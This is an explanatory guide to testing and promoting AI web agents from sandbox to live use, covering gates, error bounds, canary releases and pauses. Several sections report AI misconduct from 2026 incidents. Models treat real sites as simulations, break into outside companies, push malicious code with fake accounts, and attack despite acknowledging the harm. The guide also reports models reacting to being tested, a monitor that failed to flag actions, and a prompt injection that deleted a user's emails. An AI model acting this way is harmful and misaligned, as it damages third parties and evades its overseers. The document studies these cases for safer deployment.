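Training can favour this kind of haste without anyone intending it. Suppose a careful agent completes 80% of its errands, while a hasty one completes 85% but makes a harmful extra change in 10%. If each completed errand earns one point, the hasty agent averages 0.85 points and the careful one 0.80, so training favours haste. If each harmful change deducts c points, the hasty agent averages 0.85 − 0.10c, which is less than 0.80 when c is above 0.5. The developer can apply this penalty by comparing the whole database before and after each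 run to find harmful changes.

Anthropic searched the reinforcement learning episodes of its model Claude Mythos 5 for cases in which the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on fake websites by reasoning that the sites weren't real. It found them in about 0.025% of episodes, or 1 in 4,000. Most were computer tasks that a flaw had made impossible to solve as intended. In one, the model bought a ticket with a colleague's payment card and reasoned that this was fine in a sandbox. In others, it submitted made-up personal details on application forms.

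It is less clear that training taught the model to do this. In the group of tasks where the behaviour was concentrated, its rate fell from about 0.65% to 0.14% during Mythos 5's training, though one would expect a rise if training rewarded it. Anthropic suggests that models trained mostly in simulations may assume they are in one when unsure. This is a plausible guess, but the company found no single root cause.

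Two of its experiments show that training affects how a model treats limits. In one, Anthropic took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and trained it on more tasks that teach boundaries, such as an impossible task that rewards the model only for giving up. On a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, this version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of the released model's training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, but now considers leaving them out a mistake.

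The other experiment used a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its scoring. In a simulated exercise, this model attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did. Bad behavior learned in flawed training can evidently spread to new tasks, though few developers would train an agent this badly.

Neither experiment varied whether the training sites reset, so the idea that resetting alone makes agents careless is still conjecture. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same sites, penalise only one for unwanted changes, and compare both on sites that neither had seen. The false tip to the Philadelphia police may not be related to the invented details on application forms, because the tip came from a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the September assessment doesn't cover it.

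### Models that think they are being tested

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's judgement, right or wrong, that it is being tested. It can distort a sandbox result in either direction. An agent that recognises an imitation shop may act carelessly because no real customer can lose money, so it looks more dangerous than it would be at a real shop. If it suspects a safety test, it may instead be unusually careful and look safer than it would be there. An agent can also mistake a live site for a test and be careless with real people.

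That last mistake was central to the four break-ins at real companies that resulted from a misconfigured sandbox. In July, Anthropic described the cases it then knew of as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that it had relied too heavily on those statements, and instead blamed *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions, and *recklessness*, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

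There is fairly good evidence of bias in Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model individual results from its incident, without the preceding context, they were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the task. Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised an attack on the company.

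Anthropic then built simulated exercises that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. It counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82%. Among newer models, Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so a fixed set of scenarios would probably have produced lower rates.

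In every harmful run, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as a simulation in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors. The models were right in these runs, which makes the rates hard to interpret. But Mythos 5 had also judged its situation to be fake on the real internet, so a developer can't assume an agent will be more careful once its actions have real effects.

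### The UK test in July

Mythos 5 also took part in AISI's July 2026 test, where it went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 11% to 35%. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In the worst run, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test.

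According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 tried the intended route anyway in 7 of 10 runs where faulty task instructions prohibited it. A web agent faces a similar choice between giving up and trying something prohibited when a shop won't change the address on an order that has already been packed. Accidentally impossible tasks spoil a test, but a sandbox should include a few deliberate ones, because an agent that has only been given solvable tasks has never had to give up.

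AISI tested whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had understood that the maintainer was a real person (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). On long tasks, a program periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary so that the model can continue. The researchers went back to the summary the model had just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was real and unrelated to the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it about the maintainer.

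The extra information changed the model's answers but not its behaviour. After about four additions, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even with all 16, it went on to attack in every run. An explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs. Anthropic's results from the PyPI incident, a separate case involving Mythos 5, were slightly different in that the model did stop when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

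This suggests that telling an agent "this shop is live" is a weak safeguard. A rule such as "do not place any order" is clearer, but a program outside the model still has to enforce it. Interviewing the agent before promotion isn't enough either, because six of the seven models in this experiment, including some from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

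### Why newer models look safer

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver an attack to an outsider. Four of the models also appear in Anthropic's replication:

| Model | Severely harmful action in Anthropic's replication | Attempted attack on an outsider in AISI's exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
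| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

Anthropic's measure includes more kinds of harm, which explains some of the difference between the columns. Still, the rates for Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of about 100. If two simulations inspired by similar incidents can produce such different rates, neither rate is a safe forecast for live use.

Both columns show a large improvement since Mythos 5. Anthropic credits its training, and its experiment with additional boundary-teaching tasks supports this, but AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved better because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended, in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Anthropic's training experiment doesn't rule out this explanation, because the company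 measured those results in simulations too.

The trend isn't the same everywhere. GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, attempted an attack in 32% of runs, compared with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5. But it also stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it may have been treating the exercise as a game. AISI recommends still counting such behaviour as important evidence of a problem, which seems right given that Mythos 5 misjudged the real internet.

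A low attack rate can also reflect obstacles more than restraint. When GPT-5.5 didn't attack, its main stated reason was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. Opus 5's was that attacking would be harmful or out of scope. A developer should read the transcripts even when a test records no attacks, because an agent held back only by obstacles may attack when a live site is easier to use or the next model is more capable.

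Models' awareness of tests is still rising. In its pre-release audit of Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a choice the model made. The range for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. But cheema pointed out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company gave little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

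### Measuring the gap

The most direct check is to run the same tasks on both tiers. Suppose a developer has copies of several shops and writes 200 errands that stop before any write. The same version of the agent attempts each errand once on the copy and once on the live site, in the same week:

| | Succeeds live | Fails live | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in the sandbox | 120 | 40 | 160 |
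| Fails in the sandbox | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

The agent's success rate falls from 80% to 65%, a gap of 15 percentage points. If b errands succeed only in the sandbox, c succeed only live and n is the total, the standard error of the gap is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here it is about 3.4 points, so the true gap is probably between 8 and 22 points. Using different errands on each tier would widen that range, because some of the difference would come from the errands.

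The 40 errands that succeed only in the sandbox are worth reading one by one. If the live site blocked the agent in 25 of them, better practice in the sandbox won't help much. If the agent kept choosing the wrong item from a rearranged menu, the developer can add that menu to the sandbox. Some of the 40 will have failed on the live site by bad luck, so the developer should repeat each errand a few times on both tiers before looking for a cause.

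Writes are harder to match across tiers. A shop testing an agent on its own website can use test accounts on both tiers and compare the resulting records. Elsewhere, the developer can use shadow mode as a partial check, by copying a sample of last week's cases into the sandbox, with the names replaced, and comparing what the agent does there with what it proposed on the live cases. If the agent handles refunds carefully in one setting and carelessly in the other, it may be responding to signs that the copy is a test.

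Developers can test whether an agent is reacting to clues that it is in a sandbox by running the same task with and without them. Obvious clues include a customer called "Test User" and a web address ending in ".test", although that ending protects well against name clashes. An ordinary address that the developer has registered is less revealing and still can't lead the agent to a stranger's site. If the agent's behaviour changes when the clues are removed, the developer should distrust the earlier results. Unchanged behaviour is weaker evidence that the results are reliable, because the agent may have noticed another clue.

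The comparison should count the agent's actions rather than rely on its explanations. The Anthropic monitor that missed the Mythos 5 incident flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when the record included the model's written reasoning, but about 50% after the company removed it.

A developer choosing between agents may need only their ranking. Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of agents that keep the same order minus the number that switch places, divided by the total number of pairs. The four models in the table of harm rates form six pairs, and only Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 switch places, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A value of 1 would mean the rankings are identical, and a value near 0 would mean that one ranking doesn't help predict the other.

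Both of those rankings come from simulations, but AISI's July test allows a small comparison with the real internet. In that test, Mythos 5 went out of scope in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, or about 3%. In AISI's later simulations, Mythos 5 attempted attacks in 60% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The ranking was the same, although the rates were two to three times higher in the simulations. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it covers only two models and the researchers designed the simulations to resemble the incident. Even a reliable ranking would only identify the safer agent, which may still do too much harm to be allowed to write to a live site.

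## Deciding on promotion and demotion

Developers should set the conditions for changing an agent's tier, called a gate, before they see the test results, because a team that has worked on an agent for months can usually find a reason to excuse a failed test. They can use simple statistics to calculate how many clean runs are needed to support a given limit on harm, and software teams have good methods for monitoring a new version once it is live. Both approaches work much better for frequent, minor errors than for rare, serious ones, so a gate should also limit what the agent can do.

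### A complete gate

Suppose a small company buys office supplies for its clients. Its employees receive about 150 requests a day and order the goods from three online shops. The company's shopping agent has been running in shadow mode on the same requests, and the company now wants it to place some of the orders. It might write this gate:

| Part | Condition |
|---|---|
| Scope | Orders of up to $100 at the three shops, for delivery to an address in the client's file. Returns, cancellations, messages and new addresses are outside the gate. |
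| Serious harms | None in 3,000 consecutive shadow-mode requests. These are charging the wrong client, shipping to an address outside the client's file, and exceeding the client's budget. |
| Minor harms | No more than 20 in the same 3,000 requests. These are mistakes the shop will take back, such as a lamp in the wrong colour. |
| Task success | A senior employee reviews 400 random requests without knowing which orders the agent proposed, and accepts at least 372 of the agent's proposals. |
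| Safeguards | In a sandbox, the control program blocks all of 200 deliberate violations, including second clicks after a lost reply. The stop switch works within a minute. Outside testers spend a week writing prompt injections for this version, and none leads to an order beyond the limits. |
| Approvers | The employees who will approve orders reject at least 40 of 50 planted bad ones. |
| First limits | 15 randomly chosen orders a day, $1,000 a day in total, and an employee's approval for each order. |
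| Decision | The head of purchasing decides within five working days and records the reasons. The developers supply the results but have no vote. Nobody can waive the limit on serious harms. |
| Demotion | One serious harm or one failed safeguard returns the agent to shadow mode the same day. So do four minor harms within 100 live orders. Any employee can use the stop switch. |
| Expiry | The approval lapses after 90 days, or when the model, prompt, tools or list of shops changes. |

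Serious and minor harms need separate limits, because a combined limit of 20 errors would let the agent charge the wrong client 20 times. A program can detect all three serious harms by comparing each proposed order with the client's file, which is useful because nobody will read 3,000 orders closely. Shadow mode can't reveal duplicate orders because no order goes through, so the gate includes a sandbox test for them.

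These numbers include a margin for chance. Twenty minor harms in 3,000 requests is a rate of 0.67%, and an agent with a true rate of 1% would cause 20 or fewer less than 5% of the time. Similarly, 372 successes out of 400 is 93%, which supports a true success rate above 90%.

Demotion can apply to only part of an agent's work. *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (2026) describes several states between "deployable" and "blocked", including conditional and restricted deployment, and lets a system move back up after a repair and a new assessment. If one of the three shops redesigns its checkout, the company can return the agent to shadow mode at that shop and keep it at its current tier at the other two.

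### How many clean runs a limit requires

The gate's figure of 3,000 requests comes from a short calculation. If an agent causes harm with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, then n runs in a row are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the harm rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If an agent's harm rate were higher, all 3,000 runs would be clean less than 5% of the time.

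With one failure in n runs, the upper bound on the failure rate becomes about 4.75/n. The developer therefore needs about 4,750 runs with only one failure to support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. One failure in 3,000 runs supports only a rate below 1.6 in 1,000.

The developer should choose the number of runs in advance or use one of the sequential tests described below. If the developer plans for 3,000 runs but continues to 4,750 when one goes wrong, the agent gets a second chance to pass by luck. An agent with a true harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

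### Why similar runs count for less

Suppose the company reaches 3,000 runs by repeating 300 saved requests ten times each. If the agent always misreads addresses that contain a flat number, and none of the 300 requests has one, the repeats will never reveal the error. In the extreme case, where each request either always or never leads to harm, the 3,000 runs provide only as much evidence as 300, so the upper bound is 1 in 100.

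Most cases fall between these extremes. If each request gets m runs and the results of runs on the same request have a correlation of r, a common approximation for the number of independent runs is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With ten runs per request and a correlation of 0.2, the 3,000 runs provide about as much evidence as 1,070 independent runs, and the bound is 2.8 in 1,000. Similarly, thousands of orders at three shops are weak evidence about a fourth, because the agent's mistakes often depend on how a shop arranges its pages.

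Safeguards can also fail together. A classifier that misses 10% of bad orders and an employee who misses 20% will together let through only 2% if their errors are independent, but could let through up to 10% if the same misleading page fools both. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) points out that common agent benchmarks don't report whether component failures are dependent, so a developer has to test the safeguards together to find out.

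### Choosing the best of many versions

Developers rarely test only one version. Suppose they try 20, each of which causes harm in 1% of runs, and promote any version that completes 300 runs without harm. A given version passes with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But the probability that at least one of the 20 passes is

1 − (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰)²⁰

or about 63%. The team will probably find a version with a spotless record, and it will be as dangerous as the 19 it rejected.

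The simplest remedy is to run the chosen version on 300 cases that weren't used to choose it, which brings its chance of passing back to 5%. The developers could instead require 600 clean runs of every version, which brings the chance that any of the 20 passes to about 5%. New cases are easy to get in shadow mode because customers send requests every day, and the company only has to freeze the agent before it starts counting.

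### Passing uncertain cases to people

An agent that makes many mistakes may still be usable if a person handles the cases it is likely to get wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for testing the agent and its human reviewers as one system. The method was applied to 16 agents and 750 audits of medical records, such as checking whether an intensive care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan.

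Each agent gave a verdict and a percentage for its confidence. A rule accepted verdicts above a certain confidence and sent the rest to a person. If the rule accepts a fraction c of the cases, a of those are correct, and reviewers get a fraction h of the others right, the reliability of the whole system is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

The researchers used half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each agent, aiming for a result five percentage points above the target to allow for chance variation. They froze the threshold and tested it on the other half. An agent qualified only if the 95% lower bound on R reached the target, which was 76% in the main comparison. Across the targets they tried, 95% of the thresholds qualified with the five-point margin and only 46% without it.

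GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to qualify, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted its errors. The formula implies that about 84% of the verdicts accepted from Sonnet 5 were correct, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and it qualified under the rule only when a person reviewed every case. GLM-5.2 needed review of 10.9% of cases and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but it failed because its lower bound was 72.5%. For all 16 agents, stated confidence was a weak signal of whether the agent was correct, with an AUC between 0.56 and 0.71, where 0.5 is no better than chance. More accurate agents weren't noticeably better at recognising their own errors.

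No clinician reviewed the cases in this study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% right, and calculated that Sonnet 5 would still qualify if they got only 68% right. Even the lower figure may be too optimistic for an agent that asks people to approve purchases, given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers rejected. A developer should measure h with planted errors, as the company's gate does. These reviews also took place after the agent had finished, which is harmless for an audit, but a shopping agent has to ask before it clicks "Place order".

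### Comparing versions with a canary release

Once the agent passes the gate, the company gives it 15 of the 150 daily orders and compares them with the orders its employees place. The company can later compare a new version of the agent with the old one in the same way.

Google illustrates the benefit with a faulty release that fails 20% of requests. If only 5% of traffic goes to this version, the whole service fails 1% of requests. This limits the damage but also makes it harder to notice, because a 1% error rate may look like normal variation. The team therefore has to record errors separately for each version.

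Both versions should also run at the same time. If the company switched entirely to a new agent on Monday and compared its results with the old agent's weekend results, a difference between weekday and weekend orders could look like a difference between the agents. Google advises choosing a few measures, perhaps no more than a dozen, that reflect problems users would notice. For the shopping agent, these could include wrong items, failed orders and complaints.

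*Introducing Kayenta* (Kaul and Phillips) describes a tool that Google and Netflix built to automate such comparisons. The tool compares the canary with a newly started copy of the old version, because a copy that has been running for weeks may behave differently for unrelated reasons. It gives the canary a score from 0 to 100. Depending on the score, Kayenta can promote the new version, roll it back or refer the decision to a person.

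The score is a weighted average based on the share of measures that pass. According to Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*, a measure fails only if the tool is 98% confident of a real difference. If a team marks a measure as critical, a large enough deterioration in it sets the whole score to zero.

This design avoids false alarms but can let a bad version through when there is little data. In one of Spinnaker's examples, response times rise by 23%, above the 20% limit, but the canary still passes because the measurements vary so much. The problem is worse for an agent with few orders. Suppose two versions each place 300 orders, and the new one makes 12 errors to the old one's 6. The error rate has doubled in the sample, but the difference could easily be luck, so the comparison wouldn't reach 98% confidence.

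A canary test that finds no difference is therefore much weaker evidence than a clean run of 3,000 requests. The canary can catch a sharp deterioration quickly, but before raising the agent's daily limit, the company should still require enough orders to bring the upper bound on the agent's harm rate below the maximum the gate allows.

### Error budgets

Google's engineers set a reliability target for a service, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding, and treat the remaining 0.1% as an error budget that the team may use up. In an example from Real Python, a service with a million requests may fail 1,000 of them, so 420 failures use 42% of the budget.

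The budget determines when the team may release changes. Under a widely copied Google policy, a team that has used up its budget for a four-week period stops all releases except urgent and security fixes. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) says the policy is meant to protect customers from repeated failures and give the team an incentive to balance reliability with new features, not to punish the team.

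The response can also escalate in steps. Under a policy described by Google Cloud, the engineers who run a service first receive an automatic alert, then ask its developers for help. They block releases if the 30-day budget runs out before anyone finds the cause.

The shopping company could allow minor harms in 1% of live orders, or three in 20 working days at 15 orders a day. Once the agent has caused three, the company stops raising the agent's limits until the next period. Stopping changes works well when the latest release caused the harms and the team has already rolled it back. If the agent now in service is causing them, stopping changes only keeps it in service, so the company's gate also needs the rule that returns the agent to shadow mode.

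### Stopping a test early

A developer watching a canary will want to stop as soon as the answer is clear, but with an ordinary statistical test, checking repeatedly increases the chance of a false alarm. If the company runs a separate test on each day's orders, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 20 days is 64%. *AdapBench* (2026), which deals with software speed tests, says the guarantee of ordinary tests collapses under repeated checking.

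Sequential tests avoid the problem. One family of them works like a series of bets. The company starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the claim "this agent causes harm in at least 1% of runs". After each clean run, it multiplies its money by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. After each harmful run, it keeps only a tenth of it.

If the claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the money doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20. The company can therefore check after every run, stop when it has $20, and reject the claim with 95% confidence.

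Reaching $20 takes about 330 clean runs, compared with 300 in a fixed-length test. With one harmful run, it takes about 590 instead of 475. In return, the company can keep testing after a failure without giving the agent an unfair second chance.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* notes that Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential test needs far fewer runs on average than a test with a fixed number of runs. With Wald's test, the tester must choose a stopping rule in advance, whereas newer betting methods remain valid whenever the tester stops.

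*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes the sequential tests Netflix uses to detect bad releases. These tests allow continuous monitoring and can stop a faulty canary automatically while controlling false alarms. The shopping company could use this kind of test by betting against the claim that the minor harm rate is at most 1%. If it multiplies its money by 10 after each harm and by about 0.91 after each clean order, two harms among the first 18 orders are enough to reject the claim.

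### Harms too rare or too serious to count

At 15 orders a day, the agent needs 200 working days to complete 3,000 live orders. Supporting a limit of 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean orders, or about 80 years. No other test would shorten that time much, because a short run of orders contains hardly any information about such a rare event.

Canary analysis can also miss such events. A single false report to the police among hundreds of ordinary form submissions is too small a difference for Kayenta to detect, even if the developer marks the relevant metric as critical. Google acknowledges in a footnote that its analysis of how canaries protect the error budget doesn't cover incidents such as a data leak.

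Error budgets are also unsuitable here. They make sense when customers accept occasional failures, such as a page that doesn't load, but one false homicide tip per thousand forms would be unacceptable.

For these harms, blocking the action is better than estimating how often the harm will occur. The company's agent can't send messages or ship to new addresses, so promotion doesn't require evidence that it would do so safely. If a serious action has to stay available, a person should approve each use, and one mistake should be enough for demotion.

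Developers can also count the attempts that a safeguard blocked, since an agent that never tries to break a limit is safer than one that a filter stops every day. Suppose the control program blocks 30 orders out of 3,000, and in tests it misses 1 violation in 100. The company can then expect roughly 1 order in 10,000 to be a violation that gets through. This estimate assumes live violations are no harder to detect than those in the tests, but it can give the company a warning long before the first real loss.

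### What cancels earlier evidence

A test result applies to a particular agent doing a particular job. Chatrath and colleagues distinguish changes by whether they could have altered what the agent did. Applied to the shopping company, their rules look like this:

| What changed | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| The acceptable error rate, or the cost of employees' time | Recalculate from the existing results |
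| The definition of an error, for example if a wrong colour now counts as serious | Score the saved runs again, or repeat them if the records lack the necessary details |
| The model, the prompt, or a tool the agent uses | Run the agent again |
| The shops or the kinds of request | Run the agent again on cases from the new shops or of the new kind |

Chatrath and colleagues require a new run only for material changes, so someone has to decide which changes are material. An agent with a new model should go back to shadow mode for the full 3,000 requests, since it may fail in different places than before. Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt hardly justifies another full run. After a change that small, the company could replay its saved cases, run the sandbox tests, and then start the corrected agent on a small share of the orders.

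Some changes happen without the company's knowledge. A model's maker may update the model without changing its name, so the company should use a fixed version where the maker offers one. A shop can also change its checkout page overnight. Running a short read-only task at each shop every morning would catch many such changes before the agent places any orders.

Evidence can also lose value when the agent hasn't changed. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its 5.1 models raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the year's cyber security incidents. Similarly, if the shopping company discovers that its sandbox wasn't resetting properly, it should discard the sandbox's results, even if they were excellent.

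### The release of Claude in Chrome

Anthropic's browser agent is a well-documented example of staged promotion. The agent could write to live websites from its release, and the company widened access to it in steps. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) describes the first step, a pilot for 1,000 subscribers in August 2025. The agent asked for permission before making purchases or taking other risky actions, and Anthropic blocked it from financial sites and some other categories of site.

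The company had tested 123 prompt injections from 29 attack scenarios. The injections succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, an email disguised as a message from the user's employer got Claude to delete the user's emails.

An 11.2% attack success rate is high for an agent that can read someone's inbox. The limit on users was sensible because the first victim of such an attack is usually the agent's own user. Anthropic looked for volunteers without sensitive setups and advised them to start with trusted sites. It wanted to get the rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release but didn't publish a target.

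Anthropic opened the agent to all subscribers on its Max plan on 24 November and to its other paid plans on 18 December. It made the agent a finished product on every paid plan in 2026, according to its *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. By default, Claude also no longer asks for approval of every action. A classifier now checks each action against the user's request.

The attack rates had fallen so far by then that the company retired its original test. No attack in it succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without the extra safeguards. On a newer test with stronger attacks from professional testers, the results were:

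| Model and safeguards | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Opus 5 without extra safeguards | 3.8% |
| Opus 5 with current safeguards | 0% |
| Fable 5 with current safeguards | 0.3% |

The first and third rows give the fairest comparison over time, because the 2025 pilot used an easier test. They also show that the best defences of November 2025 were weaker than they seemed. Anthropic extended the agent to its Pro, Team and Enterprise plans the following month. Requiring outside testers to try new attacks before each expansion might have revealed the weakness at the time.

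A test with no successful attacks still has a margin of error. The Decoder reports another browser test in which Opus 5 resisted attacks in all 129 scenarios. By the rule of three, this supports an attack success rate below about 2.3%, and only for similar attacks. On a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 tries succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases.

### Anthropic's pause and restart in 2026

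Anthropic also provides a public example of demotion. After it disclosed break-ins by its models on 30 July 2026, the company paused outside cyber security tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks, it also stopped using the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which it trains unreleased models. OpenAI had committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

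Anthropic described on 31 August what it had put in place before restarting:

| Activity | Safeguards and conditions | Status on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Its own cyber security tests | A live classifier that blocks escape attempts, a search of recent tests for escapes, and stronger isolation for high-risk sandboxes | Running |
| Outside cyber security tests | Testers commit to Anthropic's safety practices | Running |
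| Most reinforcement learning | A similar live classifier in the riskier environments | Running |
| Some high-risk training environments | Manual review or an improved classifier | Still paused |

Restarting in parts was sensible, because each activity could resume when its own safeguards were ready. But Anthropic published no measurable condition for restarting, such as the share of escape attempts the classifier had to block, so outsiders can't tell how close the company came to keeping the tests paused. It also restarted before it had finished investigating why the models behaved as they did. That is defensible, since proper isolation would have prevented the break-ins whatever the models' reasons.

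The pause seems to have been too narrow. It covered cyber security tests and risky training of unreleased models, but the false tip to the Philadelphia police came from neither. Anthropic didn't switch off live internet access for all internal evaluations until October. After an incident, a developer should find out which other agents have the same access and demote them too, at least until someone has checked their logs.

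People can weaken a strict gate by dismissing its warnings. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. But human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training too long. A gate should therefore record every dismissed warning, and a second person should check a sample of them.

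### What strict gates cost

Strict gates take up staff time. During the security effort that began in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Each reassigned team had to meet set conditions before returning to its earlier work. Google's *Embracing Risk* counts such work as an opportunity cost, because engineers who reduce risk aren't building anything new for users.

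Suppose the agent would save the shopping company four minutes on each request. At 150 requests a day, the 3,000 requests required by the gate would take 20 working days and delay savings of up to 200 hours. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would require 30,000 requests, or 200 working days. The agent's model would probably be out of date by then, and replacing it would invalidate the evidence, so the agent might never pass the gate.

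Delay can also keep a worse agent in service. A company that still used Opus 4.5 with the safeguards of November 2025 would be exposed to many attacks that Opus 5 now resists. Testing the new model for another six months would prolong that exposure. The gate for replacing a live agent should therefore compare the new version with the one it would replace. Google's error budget policy exempts security fixes from release freezes for a similar reason.

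People stop taking a gate seriously if it raises too many false alarms. Google warns that operators may disable or ignore a noisy canary test. But checks that take little effort can be worthwhile. According to Google Cloud, the navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents.

The best way to reduce the delay is to be strict only where mistakes are serious. If a wrong lamp costs $20 to return and the agent makes a minor mistake like this in 1% of its 15 orders a day, the company loses about $3 a day. Using the agent for those orders would save most of an hour of work, even with an employee approving each one, so months of further testing to prevent wrong colours would be a waste. The company can let the agent reorder items that a client has bought before while it keeps collecting evidence on larger purchases. It shouldn't shorten the test for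 charging the wrong client, because the client may leave even after a refund.
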